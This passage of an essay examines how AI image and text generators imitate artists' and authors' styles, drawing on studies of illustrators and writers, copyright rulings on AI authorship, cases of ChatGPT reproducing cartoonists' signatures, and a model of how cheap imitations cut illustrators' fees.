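Fine-tuning works even if the original training data contained almost nothing by the artist. A popular technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers first developed for language models in 2021. A generator contains many weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction:

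*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, *B* has 768 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 768 columns. Each contains 6,144 numbers, so the computer trains only 12,288, about 2% of the number in *W*. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a 768-by-768 grid, so the correction can be added to *W*. Training works as before, with noisy versions of the artist's pictures, but changes only *A* and *B*.

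The correction's small size limits what it can do, because *A* reduces the 768 incoming numbers to 8 and *B* builds the whole correction from those 8. Almost everything in the original model therefore stays in place, including whatever ability it has to draw elephants. This lets a user ask for a zoo in the style of an illustrator who never draws animals. Her portfolio may supply the colours and the line, but it doesn't show how she would draw an elephant, so that has to come mostly from other people's pictures.

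The best-known early case of fine-tuning on one illustrator used another technique, DreamBooth. Google researchers announced it in August 2022 as a way to add a new person, object or style to a generator using a few images. They withheld the code because of possible misuse, but an engineer at another company published a version 11 days later.

That autumn Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned from an email that someone had trained an AI model on her illustrations. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed both Mengert and the model's creator, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comics. Kalu had not known her work before he helped another Reddit user who was getting poor results from it. He fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations, which took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. He then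 released the model for anyone to use, and users typed her name to get the style.

In the most popular comment on Reddit, a user asked how Mengert must feel now that thousands of people could copy her work "almost exactly". Mengert didn't think they could. She told Baio that AI could "kind of mimic brush textures and rendering" and pick up some colours and shapes, but she called these the most superficial part of art. She thought she got hired for appealing characters that people could relate to, and she did not see the model making the decisions she would make. Part of her complaint was that the tool carried her name but, in her view, did not reproduce her style.

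She would have refused permission, and she could not have given it for many of the pictures because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. When Baio passed on her reaction, Kalu said it was fair enough, gave the model a generic name and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. Two days later he released a model trained on another artist, James Daly III.

### Four illustrators look at their copies

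Mengert was judging a model that somebody had made without asking her, so she had good reason to dislike it. Porquet and colleagues set up a friendlier test. They approached seven illustrators, and four agreed to take part, two women and two men aged 29 to 33 with eight to eleven years in the profession. One of the researchers had worked as an illustrator and had got to know them during a year of fieldwork.

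The researchers took 30 pictures from each portfolio, captioned them automatically, and used LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on each set. The illustrators then spent two to three hours generating pictures with the model trained on their own work. They could use any prompts, but everyone had to try "the last supper". Afterwards they looked at one another's results.

At first, the artists struggled to see any resemblance between the generated images and their own work. When they looked more closely, they began to recognise parts of their styles. One man liked the texture of the clouds, which he said was a prominent feature of his work. Another liked some shadows under an arm. The artists responded especially well to the colour, and several were pleased with the shading.

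But together the pieces did not form a style. One artist recognised a texture of hers but couldn't tell whether it was supposed to be grass or rocks. She uses a different texture for each, and the model had mixed them. Another had used a certain neon green before but would not have put it with those other colours. In both cases the model had reproduced a feature without following the artist's rule for when to use it.

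Some of the illustrators saw a better likeness when they wrote the prompts themselves. One asked for a person asleep under a huge flower on an island at dusk, with birds flying overhead. Another, who enjoys drawing Humpty Dumpty, spent a long time on him and specified the big hands, blank smile and bow tie. Generic prompts such as "two persons talking" gave weaker results. The illustrators' prompts included some of their own choices, so the better copies were partly their own work.

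None of the four thought the model had really succeeded with their own style, but they were more generous about one another's. "They got him," one woman said of a colleague's copy. The sharpest disagreement was about the other woman's line. She found the images lacked the joy she takes in a single line, which she makes thicker in some places and thinner in others. Her colleague, looking at the same images, was disturbed by how well the model had imitated her brushwork, although the colleague admitted she didn't know the work very well.

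Porquet and colleagues explain such disagreements by treating style as a boundary object, something that several groups recognise as the same thing but use in different ways. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989. An engineer may use the word "style" to mean the visual features that a model can extract from 30 files, while an illustrator may mean the judgement she uses to decide how to draw the next picture, and a client may mean a look that suits the brand. When an engineer says that a model has copied an illustrator's style and the illustrator says that it hasn't, each may be right in their own sense of the word. The researchers also argue that such a copy serves clients better than artists.

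The idea that every group has its own version of style explains how people can argue about style while meaning different things by it. But it can also protect the illustrators' view from criticism, because no result could then show that an illustrator had misjudged a copy. It is better to ask whether she sees something that other people miss or doesn't want to believe that a machine can do her job.

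The participants favoured the first explanation. One of the men said he measured the copy against a database of his own work in his head. If he is right, close friends should also notice small errors, and they did. The woman who said "they got him" also said a shoe buckle was not like him at all. She had no stake in his style, so this is some evidence against mere vanity. But friends may be loyal as well as observant, and everyone knew the pictures were machine-generated. A fairer test would have mixed them with real ones the judges had never seen.

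The sample is also very small, and people who found the idea too confronting had already refused to take part, so it is less surprising that none of the four participants feared replacement. No clients took part, so the study's findings about clients' standards come from illustrators. The model used, Stable Diffusion 1.5, dates from 2022. Porquet and colleagues reply that the criticisms concern the logic of separating style from content, which later systems share. That may be true, but mixed-up grass and rocks could just as easily result from a weak model.

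### What newer image generators can do

By 2026, users no longer needed to train a model to work from an artist's pictures, because the leading generators accepted reference images along with the prompt. *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a larger benchmark. In 130 of its tasks, the generator received pictures that shared a style, with no description of the style in words, and had to make another picture that belonged with them.

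| Generator | Score for continuing a style (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 92 |
| GPT Image 1 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 90 |
| FLUX.2 (open) | 62 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 44 |
| Emu3.5 (open) | 44 |
| BAGEL (open) | 39 |

An AI judge gave the scores. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters across the whole benchmark (a correlation of 0.77), but that does not show how well it judges style. The tasks mix artists' work with product designs, and many pictures could count as correct. Liu and colleagues note that open-ended tasks are forgiving. The same Gemini and GPT models scored much lower on puzzles with only one right answer.

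Even people may not agree on what a successful imitation is. In a small pilot for *StyleJudge* (2026), two members of the research team rated the same 50 examples of style transfer, and their scores correlated at only 0.25, which could be chance at that sample size. An AI judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.19. A score of 90 still suggests that the best models can now produce a picture that looks like it belongs with a few examples, which the illustrators in New York rarely thought their models had done. But given how weakly these ratings agree, it doesn't mean that a generator has captured 90% of a style.

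Generators still have difficulty choosing stylistic features that suit the subject, at least when the user relies on an artist's name. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked generators for scenes in the style of Van Gogh without mentioning any of his trademarks. Three people checked each image for four of these trademarks: the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*, a strong blue and yellow palette, heavy paint, and cypress trees. At least one appeared in 77% of the images from GPT-Image-2 and 70% of those from Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image). A third of GPT-Image-2's images included cypresses.

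Similarly, GPT-Image-2 added unrequested calligraphy to 54% of its images in the style of the Chinese painter Qi Baishi. Xing and colleagues also asked for modern subjects that do not appear in Van Gogh's work. Systems that can rewrite a request before passing it to a generator often replaced modern things with older ones. For example, a motorway became a country road, and an airport gained stone arches.

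These numbers may overstate the problem, because thick paint is often right for Van Gogh. He is also an extreme case, since few illustrators have one picture so famous that it dominates everything else under their name. Xing and colleagues reduced the errors with a system that plans which parts of the scene to keep, looks up suitable paintings and lists the clichés to avoid. With the commercial generators, it cut the share of images with an unwanted trademark to 52%.

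Half is still a lot for a system designed to prevent the problem. This is also the same kind of failure as the neon green, since the model associates a feature with the artist's name and uses it where the artist might not have. Van Gogh painted differently in Paris than he did a few years later in Saint-Rémy, but GPT-Image-2 tended to use the same swirling strokes for both periods.

### A blind test with writers

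Experiments on prose have corrected one of the main weaknesses of the illustrators' study by not telling judges which texts came from a machine. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three language models received the same task. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and had to follow a detailed description of its content. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine-made. No writer judged their own work.

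When the models were given only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations for likeness to the author and for quality. General readers saw no difference in likeness and preferred the models' writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned one model, GPT-4o, separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. This reversed the writers' verdict:

| Estimated chance of choosing the fine-tuned model's excerpt | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
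| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

On style, the trained writers had a 74% chance of preferring the machine's text, which is odds of about three to one. The paper reports this preference as an odds ratio of 8.16. That number is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the three-to-one ratio.

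For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt as the closer imitation more than half the time, and how much the author had written made no clear difference. Fine-tuning worked partly because it removed habits typical of AI writing, such as clichés. A leading AI detector caught 97% of the earlier machine texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, although turning that text into a publishable book would take a lot of human work.

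This is much stronger evidence than four people's opinions of their own copies, and it counts against the idea that experts can always see through an imitation. However, the fine-tuned model competed against other imitators. The experiment shows that it did Han Kang better than a talented young American writer did, which is a lower standard than writing as well as Han Kang. (For authors who do not write in English, the researchers used books by a single translator, so part of the style that the model learned was the translator's.)

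The prompts also determined some of the content. In one example from *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the task was to write a particular passage from a novel by Ottessa Moshfegh. The prompt already specified what should happen in the passage, much as the illustrator had chosen Humpty Dumpty and his bow tie before the model produced anything. The experiment tested whether a model could write a given scene in an author's voice, not whether it would have thought of a scene worth writing or could keep the voice going for 300 pages.

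### Can a picture contain a process?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred AI-generated texts, then interviewed them. Many were no longer confident that they could tell good AI writing from human writing. Some changed their account of what writing is for and put less weight on the quality of the text and more on the process and intention behind it.

The view that style is a process was not invented in response to these experiments, since Wollheim was already developing it in the 1970s. *Unlimited Editions* (Leitch and Chen, 2025) applies a similar view to generated pictures. It argues that a style is the result of an artist's struggle with influences and technical limits, as well as a visual appearance. The Impressionists could work outdoors because paint had recently become available in metal tubes, and they painted quickly, with loose brushstrokes, because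 the light kept changing. A generator can produce similar brushstrokes without working under those conditions.

Porquet and colleagues say that generated copies resemble an artist's style only in the way that a bee's wing resembles a bat's. The two wings do the same job but have different origins, whereas a bat's wing and a human hand look different but share a structure.

All this may be true and still make no difference to a buyer, because no finished picture contains the process that made it, even one drawn by hand. Leitch and Chen reply that artists die and leave a limited number of works, and that this scarcity gives the works their value, while an endless supply is worthless. This reasonably explains why a collector would pay for a Renoir but not for a perfect imitation. It applies less well to a drinks company that wants to print a picture on thousands of bottles and does not care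 how many more the artist will draw.

The process matters to a commercial client when it changes the picture. An illustrator's old pictures contain most of what a generator needs if a company wants twenty more versions of a scene she has already drawn, but much less if a magazine wants a subject she has never drawn. The New York illustrator whose work changes with each unfamiliar job said that her model could not change in the same way, because "you can only reproduce what has already been done". This is too strong as a claim about generators in general, since they can combine old features in new ways. Her clients are better placed than she is to judge whether generators can do this as well as she would, but none of these studies asked an art director to compare an illustrator's pictures with a generator's without knowing which was which.

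## Who is the author when work is directed, copied or generated?

An art director normally knows who made a commissioned picture, but would not in a blind comparison. We usually assume that a picture's author is the person who thought of it and made it. This assumption has never fitted commercial art very well, and it fits generated pictures even less well.

### The lone originator and its critics

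The idea of the author as a lone originator is only a few centuries old. In *The Genius and the Copyright* (1984), the literary historian Martha Woodmansee quotes a German economic dictionary of 1753 that lists the writer alongside the papermaker, typesetter, printer and bookbinder as people who work on a book. German writers were then trying to make a living from sales of their books, while publishers in neighbouring states reprinted successful ones without paying them. The writers needed to explain why a book was still theirs after somebody had bought a copy.

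In 1793, the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte argued that the buyer of a book owns the paper, and any reader who understands the ideas can share in them. But the form of the ideas remains the author's, he said, because nobody else thinks in quite the same way. This comes close to claiming ownership of a style, although copyright later protected particular texts and pictures instead.

In England, much of the argument that authors own their work came from booksellers, who benefited from it. Mark Rose explains in *Authors and Owners* (1993) that a statute of 1710 limited the term of copyright. London booksellers, who had bought their rights from authors, replied that authors had a natural and permanent property in their work, which they could sell. The House of Lords rejected permanent copyright in 1774, but the idea of the author as an owner survived.

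Foucault gave the best-known critique in a 1969 lecture, *What Is an Author?* He said that a private letter has a signer but doesn't have an author in the way a novel does. The novel has what he called an "author function", meaning that society uses a name to group certain works together, interpret them and hold somebody responsible for them. This function varies with the period and the kind of work.

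Attribution also affects prices. In the 1980s, specialists concluded that *The Man with the Golden Helmet*, a much-loved Rembrandt in Berlin, was by someone else in his circle. The painting had not changed, but no dealer would have valued it as a Rembrandt again. For an illustrator, a name under a magazine portrait helps the next client find them, and a signature style can partly serve the same purpose when the magazine prints no name.

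These histories show that the idea of the author served people's interests, but that doesn't mean nobody originates anything. Donegan still needed Yoon, or someone with Yoon's habits, to get that portrait of Action Bronson.

### House style, assistants and work for hire

Floyd Gottfredson drew the Mickey Mouse newspaper strip for about 45 years, but it carried Walt Disney's signature. Carl Barks drew Donald Duck comic books from the 1940s to the 1960s without credit. Readers noticed that some stories were better than the rest and called their unknown maker "the good duck artist". Fans did not learn his name until around 1960.

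Barks had a recognisable style inside a house style, which is hard when every duck has to look like Disney's. But he earned little from it, because a publisher who admired the good duck artist had no way of finding him. Don Rosa, a later duck artist, had the opposite problem and had to trademark his own name so that Disney could not use it without permission and payment, according to a reader's comment on The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026).

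Publishers sometimes enforced a house style on artists they had hired for their individual styles. Jack Kirby was one of the most distinctive artists in American comics when he moved to DC in 1970 and began drawing *Superman's Pal Jimmy Olsen*. DC had other artists redraw his Superman faces to match its usual version of the character.

Work credited to one person may also have been made by several. Bob Kane's contract gave him sole credit for Batman. The writer Bill Finger, who had contributed much of the character and the costume, got official credit only in 2015, decades after his death. Sheldon Moldoff drew Batman stories for Kane that appeared under Kane's name for more than a decade.

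*Authors at Work* (2003), by the legal historian Catherine Fisk, traces how employers became legal authors. For much of the nineteenth century, American courts tended to assume that employees owned the copyright in what they created, unless they had agreed otherwise. In 1862 a court let the playwright Dion Boucicault keep the copyright in a play he wrote while working for a New York theatre. Later judges increasingly held that taking a job implied an agreement that the employer would own the work. The Copyright Act of 1909 then defined "author" to include employers.

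In one of the leading cases, *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing* (1903), the Supreme Court decided that copyright could protect commercial art, in this case circus posters. Justice Holmes argued that the posters deserved protection because even modest art contains "something irreducible, which is one man's alone". He saw no difficulty in a printing firm owning the copyright, since it had paid the artist to make them.

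Under current American law, work for hire covers what employees make as part of their jobs. It covers a freelancer's picture only if both sides sign an agreement and the picture falls into one of nine categories, which include contributions to magazines and parts of films. A client who wants to own an advertising poster must usually buy the copyright. The artist or her heirs can cancel the sale after 35 years, which they cannot do with work for hire. British law also gives employers the copyright in their employees' work, but the employee is still legally the author.

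Fisk has also written about credit, which matters most to people who own nothing else in their work. A concept artist cannot reuse a character in her next job, but she can say she designed it. An agreement that bars her from showing the work takes away this benefit too.

### Four candidates for one picture

Suppose a designer at the drinks company wants a poster. She types "an elephant in a zoo drinking lemonade" into the generator and adds the name of the New York illustrator who never draws animals. The generator returns four pictures, and she picks the third. Who is the author of that picture?

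The designer had the idea and chose the result, but she didn't decide how the elephant stands, how far to distort it or whether the bars cross its face. Donegan did more for the Bronson portrait, since she negotiated details with Yoon, and nobody calls Donegan its author. For decades, New Yorker cartoonists such as Peter Arno bought jokes from gag writers and signed the cartoons they drew from them.

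Some precedents also support the designer. Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and museums credit him as the artist. Some working cartoonists now do something similar on a smaller scale. The Daily Cartoonist describes how Joe Dworetzky and Mark Fiore use AI as an assistant, and reproduces a cartoon of Elon Musk and Sam Altman that Dworetzky generated with ChatGPT. Unlike the elephant poster, which only shows an elephant, a political cartoon makes a point that may matter more than the drawing, so it would be odd to say that Dworetzky contributed nothing.

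The poster's palette and line come from the imitated illustrator's earlier pictures, but she made no decisions about the poster. If she were its author, she would also be responsible for it, even if she hated it. British law lets her object when somebody falsely credits her with a work, which would make little sense if being imitated made her the author. She may still deserve payment or control, but for a reason other than authorship.

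When a style belongs to a studio, it is hard to say which artist is being imitated. In March 2025, ChatGPT users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli, a trend that iMEdD reports took the chatbot past 150 million weekly users. Many animators had drawn the films that the pictures resembled, but users thanked or blamed the studio or its co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki.

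The developer built the system that supplied the details the prompt left out, so the developer had more influence over the elephant than a camera maker has over a photograph. But nobody at the company knew the system would produce an elephant. OpenAI's terms give users the rights, "if any", that the company has in an output.

Pilati and Tartari (2025), in *Copy, Paste, Create*, argue that intention in generative systems is spread across people and machines, and that designers, dataset curators, prompt engineers and end users together author the happy accidents a generator produces. This is a fair description of how the picture came about, but it doesn't settle who should sign the poster or get the fee. Their list also leaves out the artists whose pictures the curators collected, although elsewhere they acknowledge that such people often go unrecognised.

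The remaining possibility is that the picture has no author. A picture can have many causes but no author, just as Foucault's letter has a signatory but no author. This seems the best answer for a short prompt, because none of the people involved made the choices that turned "an elephant drinking lemonade" into this particular picture. If the designer had drawn the elephant herself and asked the generator only to colour it, she would be the author of at least the drawing.

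### The human authorship rule

American law is nearly the same. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. It pointed out that the statute ties copyright to an author's lifespan, heirs and signature, none of which a machine has. Thaler also argued that the picture was work for hire and he was the employer. The court replied that the law may treat an employer as the author, but a human still has to create the work. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

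That settled whether a machine can be an author, but not when a person who uses one can be. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, at least with the generators then available. One example was a long prompt for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the generator supplied these, and it also added a stray human hand to hold the newspaper.

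Jason Allen is challenging this view in court. He made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the generator Midjourney and won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he used more than 600 prompts and compares the generator to a camera. He relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court recognised a photographer as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde.

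The comparison with photography gives Allen limited support. In 1884 the Court emphasised that the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen could only ask for such things. His six hundred attempts show persistence and may show good taste, but art directors also choose among finished pictures. His best argument is that a street photographer also controls very little, yet gets a copyright for choosing when to press the button.

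The Office would have allowed Allen a narrower claim, since it offers protection to people who limit their claim to their own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026). Allen had edited the picture in Photoshop, but he refused to disclaim the generated parts. His case was still undecided in July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

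The US Copyright Office's registration for the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures, which Midjourney had generated. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly selected parts of a generated image and had the software replace them. That registration also covered the human selection and arrangement but not the generated pieces.

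Some other countries protect computer-generated works that have no human author. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the arrangements necessary for such a work as its author and protected the work for 50 years, although the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. The drinks company's designer, or her employer, might qualify as the author under this rule. Ukraine avoids the word "author" and gives generated works a separate right that lasts 25 years.

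In China, the Beijing Internet Court decided in 2023 that a man who had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion was its author, because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture to pay him 500 yuan, about $70. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, because their maker could not show enough of a creative process. So the Chinese courts apply much the same test as the US Copyright Office, but are more willing to find that a prompter has passed it.

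### What a client cannot own

If the drinks company prints the elephant generated from that short prompt, copyright would not stop a rival in the United States from putting the same elephant on its own bottles. Trademark law might still stop the rival from using the company's name or logo. If the company hires an illustrator instead, it can buy an exclusive licence or the whole copyright. American law therefore gives clients a reason other than quality to hire a human artist.

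The reason is stronger for some jobs than for others. A games company may want to sell toys of a character for twenty years, so it needs to be able to stop others from selling them. A shop that posts a picture for one weekend sale has little reason to care if someone copies it afterwards. In its 2025 guidance, Netflix told its production partners to get written approval before generating main characters or other central visual elements, as one would expect from a company whose business depends on owning them.

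A client can also try to satisfy the rule cheaply by generating a picture and paying an artist to rework it. If the artist gives the elephant a hat and redraws its face, the client can claim the hat and the face. Anyone can copy the rest, but a rival looking at the poster cannot easily tell which parts the artist changed. A cautious rival may therefore copy none of it, which gives the client most of the benefit of owning the whole picture.

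A freelance illustrator who sells a client the copyright in a picture she secretly generated with AI may have no copyright to sell. If her contract promises that the work is original, she could also be liable for breaching it.

No one knows how many commissions the rule has saved. It probably helps least with the cheap, short-lived pictures that clients find easiest to generate.

### False signatures

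In August 2026, just after the singer Dolly Parton died, a fan of hers asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon". The chatbot drew Parton entering heaven arm in arm with the actor Tim Curry, who had died the same month, and signed the picture "BLOPER", the pen name of Brendan Loper, a New Yorker cartoonist who had nothing to do with it. The cartoon got tens of thousands of likes, shares and comments. Loper heard about it from his twin brother, and then strangers began writing to ask whether he had drawn it.

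TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) summarises an investigation by Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, which found more than 15 cartoonists whose signatures ChatGPT had reproduced. The New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, but a spokesperson for the magazine said it had never allowed anyone to train on its cartoons. OpenAI would not explain how its models had learned the signatures. After Nieman Lab contacted the company, ChatGPT began showing a warning when users asked for New Yorker-style cartoons, but it still signed some generic cartoons with real names.

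The model most likely adds a signature as a feature of the style, since cartoons of this kind usually have one scrawled near the bottom. Other generators similarly add cypress trees to images in the style of Van Gogh. Loper, however, thinks of his signature as a "certificate of authenticity" that he puts only on work he made himself, as quoted in The Daily Cartoonist.

The Parton cartoon made his signature a less reliable sign of who drew a picture. Cartoons often circulate online without the magazine page around them, so the name in the corner may be a reader's only way to trace one to its maker. If his name also appears on pictures he never drew, it is less useful to readers and to him, and he can be blamed for other people's bad jokes. He probably didn't lose a commission, since a fan making a tribute on Facebook was unlikely to hire him.

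Jason Adam Katzenstein, another of the affected cartoonists, sees it as an attack on labour. The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* reports that he told Nieman Lab the aim was to make cartoonists obsolete "because we cost money and take time". The signatures are poor evidence of that aim, because a company that wanted to replace cartoonists quietly would be unlikely to print their names on the replacements.

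Loper was credited with a picture he hadn't drawn, but other cartoonists have lost credit for their own work, an abuse closer to ordinary plagiarism. The Daily Cartoonist also reports that ToonAmerica, a Facebook account, ran drawings by editorial cartoonists such as Pedro Molina and Rick McKee through an AI program and posted the nearly identical results under its own signature.

### Accusations and labels

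In December 2022, moderators banned the Vietnamese digital artist Ben Moran from Reddit's main art forum for posting what they took to be AI art. He had painted the image as a book-cover commission, and he offered to show the layered working file. A moderator replied that it didn't matter whether he had painted it, because it looked so much like AI. The moderator also advised him to find a different style, which amounts to starting again for an artist who earns a living from their current one.

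People who accuse an artist of using AI are sometimes right. In January 2024 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of the card game Magic: The Gathering, insisted that a human had made one of its promotional pictures, then admitted a few days later that parts of it came from AI tools. But even skilled accusers will often be wrong if most of the pictures they judge were made by humans. *Organic or Diffused*, a 2024 study from the University of Chicago, found that artists with experience of spotting AI images classified a little over 80% of pictures correctly. If such an artist judges 1,000 pictures, 100 of them generated, and is right about 80% of each kind, she will correctly flag 80 generated pictures and wrongly flag 180 human ones. About 70% of her accusations will be false.

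Labels could replace some of this guesswork, but they have produced false accusations too. In 2024 Meta put the label "Made with AI" on photographs taken with cameras and touched up with ordinary editing software. After photographers complained, it changed the label to the vaguer "AI info". The games shop Steam relies on developers to declare the AI content in their games, so the accuracy of its labels depends on their honesty. *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reports that ArtStation, a portfolio site where games studios look for artists, was still stepping up its measures against AI art in September 2026.

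The EU's AI Act requires visible labels on deepfakes, which it defines as generated material that resembles real people, things or events and could pass as authentic. A generated picture of an elephant in an illustrator's style would probably not count as a deepfake.

A label can change how people judge a picture. For *Humans versus AI* (2023), the psychologist Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled each one as made by a human or an AI. Participants rated the pictures labelled as human higher, and the difference was larger for profundity and worth than for beauty. Since every picture was AI-generated, the label alone must have caused the difference. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, published the same year, reported experiments in which people rated work labelled as human as more creative when they saw it next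 to work labelled as AI.

These experiments illustrate Foucault's author function, since people use what they know about a picture's origin to decide how much there is to find in it. They also make it harder to apply the blind tests with writers, in which general readers preferred the fine-tuned model's prose, to ordinary reading, where people usually see a name on the cover. But the participants rated pictures on a screen with no money at stake, so the experiments don't show whether buyers will pay extra for human work. Someone who buys a bottle of lemonade is also rarely told who drew the elephant on it.

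### Seventeen painters over five years

Most studies of how artists feel about AI ask them once. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, questioned and interviewed the same Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. They began with 17, of whom 11 were professionals in games, publishing or design and six were hobbyists. The painters scored their agreement with statements such as these from 0 to 10:

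| Average score | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive about using AI in creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI work need clarifying | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

In 2022 many of the artists called AI pictures garbage or soulless. One asked what her signature meant if people couldn't tell the difference, since her name "used to guarantee originality". Within two years most were using the tools, often because colleagues and clients expected it. Their average agreement that AI could reproduce some aspects of style rose from 0.3 to 6.4 by 2024. Professionals ended up more favourable than hobbyists, who could more easily refuse to use the tools.

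By 2025 some painters were deciding which parts of a picture had to remain their own work. The painter who had worried about her signature now drew the sketch by hand, let AI colour it, and then corrected and finished it herself. Another always kept some part for herself, such as a character's face, because "that's where I feel my identity still lives". Like the Copyright Office, these painters separate human from generated material, but they decide what to keep by what matters most to them. The illustrator in New York who takes such joy in a single line would presumably mind handing over the drawing more than the colouring.

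Some of the painters had complaints despite their acceptance. Five reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One had gone from a single concept drawing a week to three a day, for almost the same salary. Six complained that AI pictures had become monotonous or too perfect, although the group's average worry about AI making art more uniform had fallen from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024. Perhaps they thought only other people's pictures were becoming more alike.

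The study is small and has some errors. It quotes a painter in 2025 who, according to its table, left after 2022. It also reports 13 participants in each of the last two years, but several of the averages are possible only with 14. But dropouts can't explain the main result. Even if everyone who left had scored zero in 2024, the average for the original 17 would still have been above 6, compared with 2.2 at the start.

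The painters' rising concern about authorship is harder to interpret, because a painter could agree that the rules need clarifying for opposite reasons. In 2022 one painter feared that AI would use her drawings without her permission. By 2024 she was using AI to generate backgrounds, so she also had reason to wonder whether she owned the result.

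## Who gains when a style can be had without its maker?

A client who uses a generator instead of hiring an illustrator saves most of the illustrator's fee. But many people who generate pictures would never have hired anyone, so we can't tell from the number of generated pictures how much illustrators lose.

### What a client will now pay

Fees for a recognisable style were already limited when designers copied styles by hand, and the same limit applies to generated copies. The most a client will pay the original artist is

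*P* = *C* + *D*

where *C* is the full cost of an acceptable imitation and *D* is the value the client puts on the difference between the imitation and the artist's own work. That difference includes how well the picture fits the brief, how reliably the artist delivers, how safe the picture is legally, and the artist's name.

Generators have reduced *C* to little more than the cost of somebody's time. Google charges $0.134 for a picture up to about 2,000 pixels square, according to a reply in David's *Pricing of nano banana?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Forty attempts would cost $5.36, or about £4. Suppose the designer on £150 a day, who needed five days to copy a style by hand, now needs half a day to write prompts, choose a picture and fix its mistakes. The imitation would then cost about £80 instead of £750.

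Suppose three clients each want a picture that would take the illustrator two days. She won't make one for less than £700, because she can earn £350 a day elsewhere.

| | Small website | Magazine cover | Luxury brand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of an acceptable picture in her style | £150 | £1,500 | £10,000 |
| Extra value of her own picture (*D*) | £30 | £400 | £20,000 |
| Most the client would pay her when a copy cost £750 | £180 | £1,150 | £20,750 |
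| Most the client will pay her when a copy costs £80 | £110 | £480 | £20,080 |

The website was never going to hire her. It would not have paid £750 for a copy either, so its old limit was only the £150 a picture was worth to it plus the extra £30. The luxury brand's limit falls by only 3%. The magazine would once have paid her up to £1,150 but now will not go above £480, so she loses the job. She loses the middle of the market, which is every client that could once afford her but values the difference at less than £620.

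The calculation assumes she can still find other work at £350 a day. If generators take that work too, she may have to accept £480 for the cover, and the harm will be lower fees instead of lost jobs. Lisa Sheehan, an illustrator quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, is busier than ever, but some clients now offer her £350 for a cover when the going rate was about £450 fifteen years ago. That is a fall of roughly half after inflation, though much of it may have happened before generators existed.

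*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a more general reason why the middle of the market might disappear. In its model, AI makes work cheaply up to some maximum quality, while a human's costs rise with the square of quality. Work slightly better than the AI's best costs a human far more to make than the improvement is worth to buyers, so nobody makes it, and only creators well above the AI's limit survive.

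They also ran a simulation with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. But they chose its settings so that some of the humans would survive and others would not, so the results can't be used to predict whether illustrators will. Their model also rates all work on one scale of quality, which suits stock pictures better than signature styles, and it keeps the AI's maximum quality fixed, although real generators have been improving.

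### Where the lost premium goes

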